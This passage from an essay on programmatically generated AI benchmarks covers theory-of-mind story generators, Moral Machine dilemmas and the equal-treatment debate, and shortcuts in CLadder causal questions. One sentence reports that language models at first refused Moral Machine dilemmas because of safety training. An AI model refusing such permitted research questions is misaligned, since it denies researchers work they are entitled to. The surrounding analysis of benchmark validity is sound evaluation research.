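A human reader agreed with the answer key on 99 of 100 questions about the bare stories. After a language model rewrote the stories as natural prose, agreement fell to 89 of another 100, probably because the prose allowed more than one reading. Sclar and colleagues kept the bare versions for the benchmark.

| Generator | What can vary | What cannot |
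|---|---|---|
| ToMi | names, objects, containers, rooms, order of three actions | how people learn things other than by being in the room |
| BigToM | setting, goal, event, whether the character notices it, direction of the question | one main character, one change, two possible beliefs; the story usually states what the character perceives |
| ExploreToM | nine actions, secret watching, distraction, number of people and events | no lies, forgetting or guessing; actions need not serve anyone's goals |

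### Other reasons to open a drawer

Suppose Maya watches Tom move the scissors from the drawer to the basket. Under the toy generator's answer key, a person who watches the move always looks in the basket, but there are ordinary reasons why Maya might go to the drawer instead. She may want tape as well, be acting out of habit, or be pretending not to have seen Tom. She may think it rude to go through the basket if it is his, or be too annoyed to use anything he has touched if they have just argued. Someone who knew her well might say that she never pays attention.

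In *The Folk Concept of Intentionality* (1997), Malle and Knobe found that people call an action intentional when the agent has a desire for an outcome, a belief that the action will lead to it, an intention to act, awareness of acting, and the skill to succeed. Most people would call a beginner's bullseye luck because the beginner lacks the skill, even though he wanted to hit it and believed that throwing the dart might do so. Malle later distinguished a person's reasons from the background to those reasons, such as upbringing, character or habit. BigToM's graph contains reasons but none of this background.

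Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, point to several attempts to list what theory of mind includes. One of them, ATOMS, has seven categories: beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge, perception and non-literal communication. It has none for character, habit or social norms. *CogToM* (2026), a similarly broad benchmark, has six tasks on belief alone and seven on non-literal communication. BigToM and ExploreToM together cover perception, belief and some knowledge, and BigToM also covers desires.

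A less obvious omission is ignorance about where someone is. ExploreToM has questions about whether someone knows a piece of news, but its location questions accept only the name of a place, so "She doesn't know" is never scored as correct. If Beth's colleagues last saw her in the kitchen, the answer scored as correct is that they think she is there until they hear otherwise. That is reasonable for five minutes, but by the next morning most people would say that her colleagues don't know where she is.

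Norms can change people's answers even when beliefs and desires stay the same. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe described a company chairman who approves a new programme purely for profit, knowing that it will also harm the environment. 82% of people said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, 77% said he did not help it intentionally. In both versions the chairman wants profit, expects a side effect and doesn't care about it, so a graph of perception, belief, desire and action gives no reason for the two answers to differ. The designer would have to add a variable for whether the side effect was good or bad.

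### Where cultures agree and differ

Sclar and colleagues say that questions about beliefs and knowledge suit a generator because their answers are unambiguous across cultures. Some evidence supports this in the simplest case. In *Synchrony in the Onset of Mental-State Reasoning*, Callaghan, Rochat and colleagues (2005) tested children in Canada, India, Peru, Samoa and Thailand, and found that most passed a false-belief task by about age five.

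Explanations of behaviour vary more across cultures. In *Culture and Cause*, Morris and Peng (1994) compared English- and Chinese-language newspaper reports of the same murders. The English reports emphasised the killers' character more, while the Chinese reports put more emphasis on their circumstances. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) studied the role of intentions in moral judgment in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones. People in all ten took intentions and mitigating circumstances into account, but to very different degrees and for different kinds of wrongdoing.

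A designer who asks only where people think objects are can therefore use one answer key for many cultures, but questions about why someone did something, or whether they meant to, may need several keys or a spread of answers for each group. Readers agreed almost perfectly with ExploreToM's answer key partly because it sticks to the first kind of question, and the check didn't compare cultures.

### Ullman's altered stories

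In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed how much a missing variable can matter. GPT-3.5 had passed two standard stories. In one, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. Ullman changed one or two details at a time so that the usual answer became wrong, and recorded the probability that GPT-3.5 still gave it.

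| Change to the story | Probability of the usual, now wrong, answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend Sam believes has told her what is inside | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
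| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

More stories from the standard template would not have revealed these failures, because the template always includes an opaque container and an uninformed newcomer. Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average score. If a machine gets 100 small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it probably hasn't learned to multiply.

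A single story is weak evidence because small changes to the text can change the result. When Ullman asked what Sam loves eating, instead of what she believes is in the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn, the right answer. An earlier version of the paper had reported that GPT-3.5 failed this question too, apparently because of an extra space in the text.

A larger experiment traced the transparent-container failure mainly to one step, inferring that a character who looks at the container recognises what is inside. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, ran 14 such stories 20 times each. GPT-4 answered correctly about 20% of the time. Adding that anyone could see inside the container made no difference. Adding that the character looked at the container raised accuracy to 40%, and adding that she also recognised what was inside raised it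 to 90%.

Gandhi and colleagues had argued that GPT-4 failed here because it misunderstood transparency, not because it lacked theory of mind. In their experience, it succeeded once the story said that the character could see through the object. Pi and colleagues' results fit this only partly, since a general statement about visibility didn't help, perhaps because the statement has to mention the character. In either case, GPT-4 failed to infer from the scene what the character knew. People make this kind of inference constantly when they judge what someone else can see. BigToM's stories usually make it unnecessary by stating what the character sees, as in "Noor sees her coworker swapping the milk".

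Later models handle most of the alterations. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles, in case the originals were in the training data. Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok-3-mini got most of the misleading-label stories right, including those with a transparent container, and all four handled the phone call. But when someone moved an object between transparent containers, GPT-5 scored half marks and the others scored zero. All four scored zero when the object was on the containers rather than in them.

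De Haan and colleagues suggest that these two alterations require a reader to picture the scene. The answer key may also account for some of the failures. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude answered that Adu will look on the chest, but the correct answer in the key is the suitcase, because Adu would see the flower on coming in. Many people might still name the chest because they take the question to be about where Adu expects the flower to be. The study reports no human answers to these stories and had only two items for each alteration. Hu and colleagues note that people also do worse on altered stories than on standard ones, although in the study they cite, the models did even worse.

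These models are no longer the newest, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October, still describes frontier models as matching people on many theory-of-mind tests but failing when the tests are changed in simple ways. How the questions are presented strongly affects weaker models. *CogBattery* (2026) tested 54 models on 14 belief questions in several formats, and between 16 and 34 of the models answered all 14 correctly, depending on the format.

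### The case for a narrow graph

Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, see a narrow graph as an advantage. They argue that nobody will ever list every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible, just as nobody tests multiplication by listing every possible problem. In their view, if the aim is to understand a system, a test should isolate the computation that connects actions with mental states and keep other demands low. They praise BigToM for doing this.

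By the same reasoning, altered stories are harder to interpret because they add demands. A system may fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't know what "transparent" means. Added details can also mislead readers. If a story says that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the bag, a reader may wonder why this was mentioned and conclude that Sam must depend on the label. Psychologists faced the same problem with children, some of whom pass simpler versions of a task after failing the usual one.

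This argument is persuasive for diagnosis. BigToM's matched conditions showed that GPT-4 reasoned well from perception to belief and poorly from action to belief, which a collection of realistic conversations could not have shown so clearly. Pi and colleagues also isolated variables by changing a few words at a time. But they could find the failing step only because Ullman had first varied something that the standard template held fixed.

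The comparison with multiplication is weaker because everyone agrees on what multiplication is, and one procedure works for every pair of numbers. Hu and colleagues leave open which computation people use to understand one another. If people explain Maya's trip to the drawer as tact or habit, rather than by inferring her beliefs from what she perceived, a system could master BigToM's graph and still misread her.

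The inference that a false-belief story isolates may not be specific to minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) gave Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, three kinds of problem. One involved a character whose belief might be out of date, another involved a photograph that might be out of date, and the third used Python code in which a variable either kept its old value or changed along with another variable. The researchers copied the output of one attention head (a component that passes information between words) from one prompt into another and measured how far the answer shifted.

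Largely the same heads mattered for beliefs, photographs and code. The pattern of effects across heads correlated at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and 0.90 between beliefs and code, where 1 would mean an identical pattern. A signal taken from the photograph problems shifted the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than a signal from the belief problems did. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, and Sahin and colleagues do not rule out some processing specific to beliefs. In people, researchers using brain imaging have found a region that responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs.

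Bloom and German made a related objection to the child version in *Two Reasons to Abandon the False Belief Task* (2000). They argued that passing the task requires other abilities besides theory of mind, and that theory of mind includes abilities the task doesn't test. A high score by Qwen on false-belief stories may mainly show that the model can keep an outdated record separate from the current facts. People use that ability to understand Sally, but also for tasks that don't involve anyone's beliefs, such as reading an old map.

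## What happens when people are offered an answer the generator left out?

A designer can work out where someone will look for a moved object, but not whom a self-driving car should hit when it can't avoid everyone. One solution is to generate the dilemmas and let people supply the answers. The Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016, did this on a very large scale, but its designers still chose which answers people could give.

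### Nine dimensions and two outcomes

Each scenario on the site shows a self-driving car in an unavoidable accident, and the visitor chooses what the car should do by clicking on one of two outcomes. In one scenario, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against the signal, while swerving kills a man, a woman and a boy inside the car.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes the program behind the site, which varies nine dimensions. Six concern the potential victims: species (people or pets), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three are whether pedestrians are crossing legally, whether a group is in the car or on the road, and which group dies if the car stays on course. Visitors see 13 dilemmas at a time. One is entirely random, and the program draws the other 12 from about 26 million possibilities,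 two for each of the six victim dimensions.

The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. For each dimension, the researchers calculated how much more often people spared characters of one kind than of the other, averaged over everything else in the scene. This average effect was 0.49 for age, which means that people choosing only between young and elderly characters spared the young about 75% of the time. The three strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. Preferences for people crossing legally and people of higher status came next. Preferences for the fit, women, pedestrians and inaction were weaker.

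Awad and colleagues acknowledged that the scenarios treat every death as certain, that none of the characters are the visitor's relatives, and that the visitors were volunteers who may not represent their countries. Visitors also could not answer that a characteristic such as gender should make no difference.

### An option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, added the missing option of treating two groups' lives equally. They surveyed 1,174 people in the United States and 1,178 in the United Kingdom, recruited to resemble each country's population. Each question concerned one dimension, such as age (whether cars should kill children to save elderly people or the reverse). They randomly assigned 1,129 participants to choose between the two groups and gave the other 1,223 the additional option of equal treatment.

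When people had only two options, 87.7% chose to save women over men. When equal treatment was added as a third option, 97.9% chose it. On the question about age, 77.3% chose equal treatment. It was the most common answer to seven of the eight questions, all except whether to save more lives or fewer.

The figures for gender are compatible, because people who think gender shouldn't matter still have to pick something when there are only two options, and a slight preference may decide their choice. Suppose 90% of a population want cars to ignore gender and 10% want them to favour women. If the 90% choose at random when forced to, 55% of all answers will favour women. If four in five of them choose to favour women, 82% of all answers will. Forced choices alone can't distinguish this second case from a population in which 82% really want cars to favour women.

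### The original team's reply

The Moral Machine team replied in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) that the two outcomes in each scene always differed in at least two ways, so a visitor who thought age irrelevant could decide on some other basis. If everyone had done so, the average effect of age would have been close to zero. Bigman and Gray's results give this some support. When gender was the only difference, people chose to spare women over men by a margin of 75 percentage points, whereas the Moral Machine found only a weak preference for sparing women.

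The team also objected that the first two options mentioned killing and the third didn't, although "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have described it just as well. Bigman and Gray had partly dealt with this in a second study of 843 Americans, where the third option was for the car to decide who to save and who to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But on half of the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 points lower than in the first study.

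Finally, the team reported previously unpublished data. After 13 dilemmas, visitors could open a page with a slider for each dimension, such as one with a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other. The midpoint meant no preference. The table compares the most common slider positions of 585,531 users with the most common answers in Bigman and Gray's first study.

| Dimension | Moral Machine choices | Sliders | Bigman and Gray, three options |
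|---|---|---|---|
| Humans or pets | strongly for humans | humans | not asked |
| More or fewer lives | strongly for more | more lives | more lives |
| Young or elderly | strongly for the young | the young | equal treatment |
| Legal or illegal crossing | strongly for legal | legal | equal treatment |
| Higher or lower status | for higher | no preference | equal treatment |
| Fitness | weakly for the fit | no preference | equal treatment |
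| Gender | weakly for women | no preference | equal treatment |
| Pedestrians or passengers | weakly for pedestrians | no preference | equal treatment |
| Staying or swerving | weakly for staying | no preference | equal treatment |

The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests, differing only on age and legality among the eight dimensions that both covered. On legality, the second study's results came closer to those from the sliders, with 53.1% of people preferring to spare those who obeyed the law, so age is the main remaining dispute.

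Each method probably pushed answers in a different direction. The sliders started at an estimate based on the user's own forced choices, not at the midpoint. More than 99% of users moved at least one slider, but they could leave the other eight alone. The team found the same pattern when it counted only the sliders that users had moved. Even then, users may have stopped short of where they would have put a slider on a blank scale. The midpoint was still the most common answer on five dimensions, which is more telling if the starting positions held people back from it. The pleasant wording in Bigman and Gray's first study, by contrast, probably drew people towards equality.

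Bigman and Gray assigned people to the two formats at random, so their study shows that adding the option changed the answers. The sliders show that some strong preferences, including the one for sparing the young, remain common when people can express indifference, although the sliders can't isolate the effect of the format.

### What treating people equally could mean

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that most people who choose "equal" treatment want impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics have no influence on the decision. A car that must hit either a man or a woman still needs a rule for what to do. It could stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between staying and swerving from one accident to the next. Staying on course is impartial, but it doesn't give both people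 an equal chance of survival, because it kills whoever is in the car's path.

The researchers put three dilemmas to 102 people: a man or a woman, a doctor or a homeless person, and a child or an elderly person. Everyone answered each dilemma three times, with a different impartial rule as the third option each time. The alternation option said that the car would kill a doctor in some cases and a homeless person in others, so people couldn't have preferred it merely because it didn't mention the killing.

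People chose the impartial option 90% of the time for gender and 74% for social status, but only 41% for age. Across the dilemmas, staying on course was the most popular rule at 76%, followed by random choice at 67% and alternation at 61%. If a designer had offered only one of these rules, the estimate of how many people want impartiality would have depended somewhat on which one.

For gender and status, impartiality was the most popular answer in every study that allowed it. The answers on age varied much more with the wording. Support for impartiality was 77% when the option was to treat the lives "equally", 61% when it was to decide whom to kill without considering personal features, and 41% when it named a specific rule. Wording may not explain the whole decline, because the studies recruited different people and the last figure, from 102 participants, could easily be off by nine or ten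 points. Still, it would be hard to defend any one of these percentages as the human answer about age.

The generator could already express all these situations, so the omission is closer to a key gap than a coverage gap. An evaluator who uses the forced choices as an answer key will count a preference as human-like even though most people reject it when they are offered the omitted answer.

### When the mix of scenarios changes the ranking

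The Moral Machine's ranking has a second problem, which adding better options would not fix. The site is a conjoint experiment, a survey that varies many attributes at random and estimates the average effect of each. An attribute's average effect depends on how often the other attributes occur.

In an invented example, a car must hit either a pedestrian or a passenger, and a table gives the percentage of people who would spare the pedestrian.

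| Pedestrian | Crossing legally | Crossing illegally |
|---|---|---|
| Child | 80% | 70% |
| Adult | 60% | 20% |

Being a child adds 20 points for someone crossing legally and 50 for someone crossing illegally. Crossing legally adds 10 points for a child and 40 for an adult. If the generator produces all four kinds of pedestrian equally often, the average effect of age is (20 + 50) ÷ 2 = 35 points and the average effect of legality is (10 + 40) ÷ 2 = 25 points, so age seems to matter more.

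Now suppose that in real accidents 90% of the pedestrians are adults and 80% are crossing legally. The effect of age becomes 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 26 points, and the effect of legality becomes 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 37 points. Legality now matters more than age, even though people's judgments of each case are the same.

*Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2022) gives the general rule. An attribute's average effect is the average of its effects in each combination of the other attributes, weighted by how often each combination occurs. The generator's average can therefore differ from the real one only if the frequencies differ and the attribute's effect varies between combinations. If being a child had added 20 points whether or not the crossing was legal, the change in frequencies would not have changed the effect of age.

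De la Cuesta and colleagues found that 88% of the conjoint studies in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 made every value of each attribute equally likely. They reanalysed one in which 1,583 people chose between invented politicians. Two thirds of the invented Republicans were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with 3 of the 296 real Republican legislators they checked. With the original frequencies, being a woman lowered a congressional candidate's support by only 0.09 percentage points. With frequencies taken from real members of Congress, it lowered support by 1.98 points for candidates with Republican profiles and raised it by 5.69 points for those with Democratic profiles. For presidential candidates, the realistic frequencies made little difference, because the effect of gender hardly depended on the other attributes.

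The same correction is hard to make for the Moral Machine. Awad and colleagues say it is extremely hard to estimate how often such dilemmas occur, since drivers who die can't report them and survivors may not have noticed one. A ranking of what matters most depends on the mix of cases, even if, as they argue, cars need rules for these dilemmas however rare they are. The strong preference for humans over pets would probably survive a more realistic mix, but the order of the weaker preferences might not.

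Realistic frequencies may not be enough either. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) found that conjoint surveys can exaggerate an attribute's effect compared with real-world choices, or get its direction wrong, although some attributes have consistent effects in both.

### Dilemmas built from causal graphs

Most of the Moral Machine's dimensions describe the victims. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, instead varied how the harm comes about. They adapted the method behind BigToM, in which a language model fills in a causal template, and chose three variables from moral psychology:

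- whether the harm is a means to a good outcome or a side effect;
- whether the harm would have happened anyway;
- whether the main character causes the harm or fails to prevent it.

GPT-4 wrote 50 scenarios, each with eight versions, making 400 items. In one scenario, an architect can renovate a park, which will improve it but leave residents without it for a while. In the inevitable version, a city mandate would cause the same disruption anyway. In the omission version, a colleague plans the renovation and the architect doesn't stop it.

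One hundred people rated 80 of these items for how permissible the action was and whether the character intended the harm, which gave 20 ratings per item. The researchers used only mild harms, because severe ones can hide the effects of other factors. People judged an action slightly less permissible, and the harm slightly more intentional, when the harm was avoidable or was a means to the good outcome. The researchers expected people to judge causing harm more harshly than failing to prevent it, but report no clear effect. However, their published estimate for permissibility is slightly in the opposite direction, with a 95% interval that excludes zero.

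GPT-4 and Claude 2 also gave lower permissibility ratings to avoidable harms and to harms used as a means. Their ratings correlated with people's, though less closely for intention, where the models often gave a neutral answer or the lowest rating.

The rating scale let people give a middling answer, but the template may have left out something that they filled in for themselves. Fränken and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed someone else would renovate the park if the architect didn't, which would make avoidable harm harder to distinguish from inevitable harm. They also note that failing to stop a colleague may seem different from failing to divert a runaway trolley, the usual example in earlier research. A graph with no variable for what other people would do can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

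### Moral Machine scores for language models

Researchers have since put Moral Machine dilemmas to language models. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models often refused to answer at first because of their safety training. People who disliked both options on the Moral Machine website could leave, so the human data doesn't include refusals.

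*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, in which 75 model configurations were each given up to 10,000 generated dilemmas. Takemoto calculated each model's average effects on the nine dimensions and measured their distance from the human averages as the square root of the sum of the nine squared differences. This distance was about 21% shorter for each tenfold increase in model size. It was also shorter for models that reasoned at length before answering, especially the smaller ones.

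A short distance means that a model's forced choices have roughly the same average pattern as those of the website's visitors. It doesn't show where the two differ, since a model that is off by 0.3 on only one dimension and a model that is off by 0.1 on all nine both have a distance of 0.3. Nor does it show that the model judges well, or that people would approve of a car that followed its choices. Suppose people's forced choices had average effects of 0.2 each for status, fitness and gender. A model that ignored all three, as most people say a car should, and matched people on everything else would have a distance of √(3 × 0.2²) ≈ 0.35, while one that also copied people's forced choices on those three would have a distance of 0.

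The human averages also combine very different populations. Takemoto notes that most of the data came from Western countries, and Awad and colleagues found a much weaker preference for the young in a group of mainly Asian and Islamic countries. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) therefore compares models with national figures. These can also be misread. Of 130 countries, Japan had the weakest preference for saving more lives, but its average effect was still positive, at 0.374, so a model that favoured smaller groups would not be imitating Japanese participants.

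Extra options affect models' answers too, though not always as they affect people's. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two patients should receive a kidney. When they could decide by coin flip, models rarely did, unlike people. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), however, every model in a pilot study chose a "balanced" option between selfishness and generosity every time. The researchers removed that option because it revealed no differences between models. This was reasonable for comparing models, but the final test could no longer record the answer they had all preferred.

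It may also matter who writes the missing option. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two options to each of 307 two-sided dilemmas. One was a compromise, and the other changed the terms of the conflict, for example by bringing in someone the dilemma had overlooked. People chose an added option 60.4% of the time when a person had written it and 62.2% when GPT-5 had. The averages for 15 language models were 41.0% and 82.0%. The human-written and GPT-5-written options belonged to different dilemmas, so authorship may not explain the whole difference. But people chose the two sets about equally often, which suggests that the models were responding to something in GPT-5's options that mattered little to people.

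## Can a system score well by learning the generator instead of the domain?

A system can match an answer key without using the rule behind it. In the toy generator's stories, Maya either leaves the room or stays, and the correct answer is the first container only if she left. A system that only checks for the word "leaves" will score 100% on all 764 million stories. If the designer then adds stories in which Tom leaves and Maya stays, the system will get them wrong, although the designer's rule still covers them. A perfect score on the original stories therefore doesn't even show that the system agrees with the designer's model.

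Such shortcuts are usually accidental. A program builds thousands of items from the same few parts, so any unintended link between a part and an answer recurs across many items, and a system that has seen enough of these items can learn it.

### CLadder's questions about causes

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each question starts from a causal graph showing which variables affect which. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), a program computes the answer from the graph and its probabilities, and a template turns the problem into ordinary sentences. The ten question types cover association (what tends to go with what), intervention (what would happen if someone changed something) and counterfactuals (what would have happened if something had been different).

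An invented example shows why the graph matters. Half of a group of patients are mildly ill and half severely. A drug adds 10 percentage points to everyone's chance of recovery, raising it from 80% to 90% in mild cases and from 30% to 40% in severe ones. But 80% of the severe cases take the drug, and only 20% of the mild ones do. Of the patients who take it, 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50% recover, compared with 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70% of those who don't. Anyone who compared only these two figures would think the drug was harmful. The comparison would be safe if severity had no influence on who took the drug, and the reader can see from the graph whether it did.

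In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used CLadder's code to generate 9,866 new questions and then looked for shortcuts. Many of the questions are about whether an intervention would increase or decrease the chance of some outcome. A system can answer nearly all of these by comparing the first two probabilities in the text and checking whether the question uses "increase" or "decrease", even when the text gives as many as seven probabilities. The same shortcut works for questions about the effect of a treatment on those who received it.

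Some answers in CLadder don't depend on the numbers. One type of question concerns collider bias, a misleading link that appears between two unrelated causes when someone looks only at cases where their shared effect occurred. CLadder calculates and displays a correlation for these questions, but takes the answer from the wording. The answer to whether one cause affects the other is always no, and the answer to whether it *doesn't* is always yes. In the easy version of the test, the designers also gave the causal effects consistent directions across 37 stories, so a system can often answer correctly by recognising the story.

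To test how well a system could score using such cues, the researchers trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many simple decision trees. They gave it surface features of each question, such as its length, its first, second and last probabilities, how these compared in size, and whether it contained phrases like "increase" or "more likely". They did not give it the graph. It correctly answered 87% of the questions held back from its training. The table compares it with two OpenAI models that reasoned before answering.

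| Type of question | Questions | Random forest | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of an intervention | 1,200 | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Effect on those who received the treatment | 1,200 | 99.0% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| Collider bias | 432 | 100% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Indirect effect, through a third variable | 1,200 | 81.5% | 93.3% | 93.5% |
| Counterfactuals with fixed rules | 960 | 48.6% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
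| All ten types | 9,866 | 86.8% | 94.7% | 93.5% |

Language models can also learn the test from examples. In tests by Clarke and colleagues, four open models that had probably seen little or no CLadder data scored between 52% and 64% on the new questions. All four scored above 80% after training on 2,000 published examples, and above 94% after 16,000. The models range from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, yet they improved at about the same rate. The researchers think this fits learning surface patterns better than learning causal reasoning, where a larger model should have an advantage.

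They then removed text that a formal solution needs. Removing the causal graph, the background conditions, or both lowered five frontier models' scores by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Removing the first probability, the second, or all of them lowered scores more, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance on questions whose answers should have become impossible to calculate.

Small changes to a question could affect accuracy more than large ones. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 attempts, but was wrong nearly every time after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working". It answered an almost identical question with different variable names correctly only 8% of the time.

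Finally, the researchers tried CounterBench, a separate generated test of counterfactual reasoning that uses nonsense words for its variables. The random forest scored 79.1%, while every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about what guessing would give.

Clarke and colleagues conclude that models most likely score high on CLadder because they have seen its data and learned its surface patterns. Public repositories contain many copies of the data, and more than 20 other evaluations have used it. Clarke and colleagues also cite a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being asked.

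### How strong is the case against the models?

The random forest shows that CLadder has shortcuts, but not that language models use them. The results for individual question types suggest that the models haven't learned the generator's patterns. The collider questions have the simplest pattern, and a model that had learned it would score 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.7% on them, and GPT-5.2 scored 58.6% even with reasoning. On questions about the effect of treatment on those who received it, no model in the study scored above 88.6%, although comparing two numbers is enough to score 99%. The models did very well on the fixed-rule counterfactuals, where the random forest was at chance. They may have found cues that the forest's features didn't include, but nobody has identified any.

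Reasoning before answering also raised GPT-5.2's score from 76.3% to 91.7% overall, and from 74.9% to 99.1% on questions about how likely something is in general. Those questions require a weighted average, which is much easier to get right by writing out the working. A model that only recognised surface patterns would presumably gain less from reasoning.

It isn't surprising that removing the graph did so little, because many of the questions don't need it. At least 2,400 of the 9,866 concern association alone. In one item from the published data, 52% of cases are "zuph", and "uvzi" occurs in 58% of these and 23% of the others. The question is whether uvzi is more likely than not. The calculation is 0.52 × 0.58 + 0.48 × 0.23 = 0.412, so the answer is no, whatever causes what. (CLadder's key says yes. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, found this error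 and seven other faulty items in a sample of 50.)

Even questions about interventions often don't need the graph. Dai and colleagues built their own generator of causal questions and found that a simpler calculation would answer 57.9% of its unfiltered questions about interventions and counterfactuals. For questions about the average effect of an intervention, the figure was 73.5%. These questions resemble a version of the drug example in which severity has no influence, so comparing the two recovery rates is correct. CLadder's proportions may differ, but it has the same general problem. The probabilities can also reveal the graph, since a competent reader who sees recovery rates listed separately for mild and severe cases can infer what to adjust for.

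Removing numbers is a tougher test, but 50% was the wrong score to expect from an honest reasoner. Suppose a question gives recovery rates with and without a drug, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and the rate without the drug is deleted. If 90% of patients on the drug recovered, the drug probably helps, because the missing rate is probably lower. Someone who guessed that the drug helps whenever the remaining rate is above 50%, and harms whenever it is below, would be right 75% of the time without having seen CLadder before.

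This doesn't explain the results when *all* the numbers were missing. But three types of question, 1,466 items in all, can be answered without numbers. A model that got 94% of these right and guessed on everything else would score about 56.5%, provided the deletions left these questions intact. Everyday knowledge about the subjects of the stories and the shortcuts may account for some of the rest. The experiment does establish that CLadder gives credit for answers that nobody could have worked out from the question.

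The CounterBench result is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. Clarke and colleagues gave the commercial models what they call a one-word prompt, presumably one that asked for just "yes" or "no". Dai and colleagues used the same test with models that could write out their working. OLMo-3.1-32B scored 68.3% in their test and 50.4% in Clarke and colleagues' test. Qwen3-4B scored 67.6% in Dai and colleagues' test, while GPT-5.5, a far larger model, scored 50.3% in Clarke and colleagues' test even with reasoning. A lack of reasoning therefore can't fully explain the low scores, and the way the questions were asked or marked probably contributed.

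CounterBench may rely on unstated conventions. Dai and colleagues discuss an item in which Blaf causes Ziklo, either Ziklo or Blaf causes Trune, and Trune leads to Lumbo through Vork. Blaf has a 20% chance of occurring. Trune has occurred, and the question is whether Lumbo would still occur without Ziklo. The expected answer is yes. That follows if "causes" means that an effect always occurs when one of its listed causes does, and never otherwise. Blaf must then have occurred, and it would still cause Trune without Ziklo. But if Ziklo can occur without Blaf, Trune might have depended on Ziklo alone. A reader who imagined a new case, rather than the one in which Trune occurred, would answer no because Blaf would probably not occur.

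The random forest's 79.1% on CounterBench is also odd, because it did no better than chance on the fixed-rule counterfactuals in CLadder, which look most like CounterBench of all its questions. Clarke and colleagues don't explain the difference. But a test on which a model can score 79.1% from surface features has strong regularities of its own, so it can't serve as a clean check on CLadder.

The training experiment has a similar weakness. For the three types of question that don't need numbers, CLadder could produce fewer than 1,200 distinct questions (only 74 for one type), and the test set included all of these questions. So the four open models were probably trained on some of the exact questions they were later tested on. These types make up only 15% of the test, so they can't account for most of the improvement.

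Dai and colleagues provide better evidence that training on CLadder can raise a model's CLadder score without improving its performance on other causal tests. They trained Qwen3-4B on examples that another team had built from CLadder. Its CLadder score rose from 71.2% to 82.0%, but its average on six other causal tests fell from 56.2% to 48.9%. A slightly larger Qwen model showed the same pattern, while a third model held steady on the other tests. When Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on their own questions, which cover 18 types in symbols, code and prose, it scored 79.0% on CLadder and averaged 66.3% on the others. Training on generated questions can evidently teach skills that carry over to other tests, but training on a narrow set may not.

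A high score on CLadder is therefore weak evidence of causal reasoning, since much simpler systems can get one. The study's results on fixed-rule counterfactuals still suggest that current models can do some causal reasoning. The evidence from open-ended questions is less favourable. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked language models 220 "what if" questions and mapped the events, states and mechanisms in each answer. They found that fluent answers often hid weak causal reasoning, with missing steps and drift from the premise.

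### bAbI and its recombined stories

The bAbI test looked solved for years. Its stories, in a format later used in ToMi, come from a small simulated world in which people move between places, pick things up, put them down and hand them over. The simulator generates a valid sequence of events and turns each one into a sentence. For example, *move(john, park)* becomes "John moved to the park". Because the simulator tracks where everything is, it can also answer questions about the story. The complete set has 20 tasks, each with its own script.

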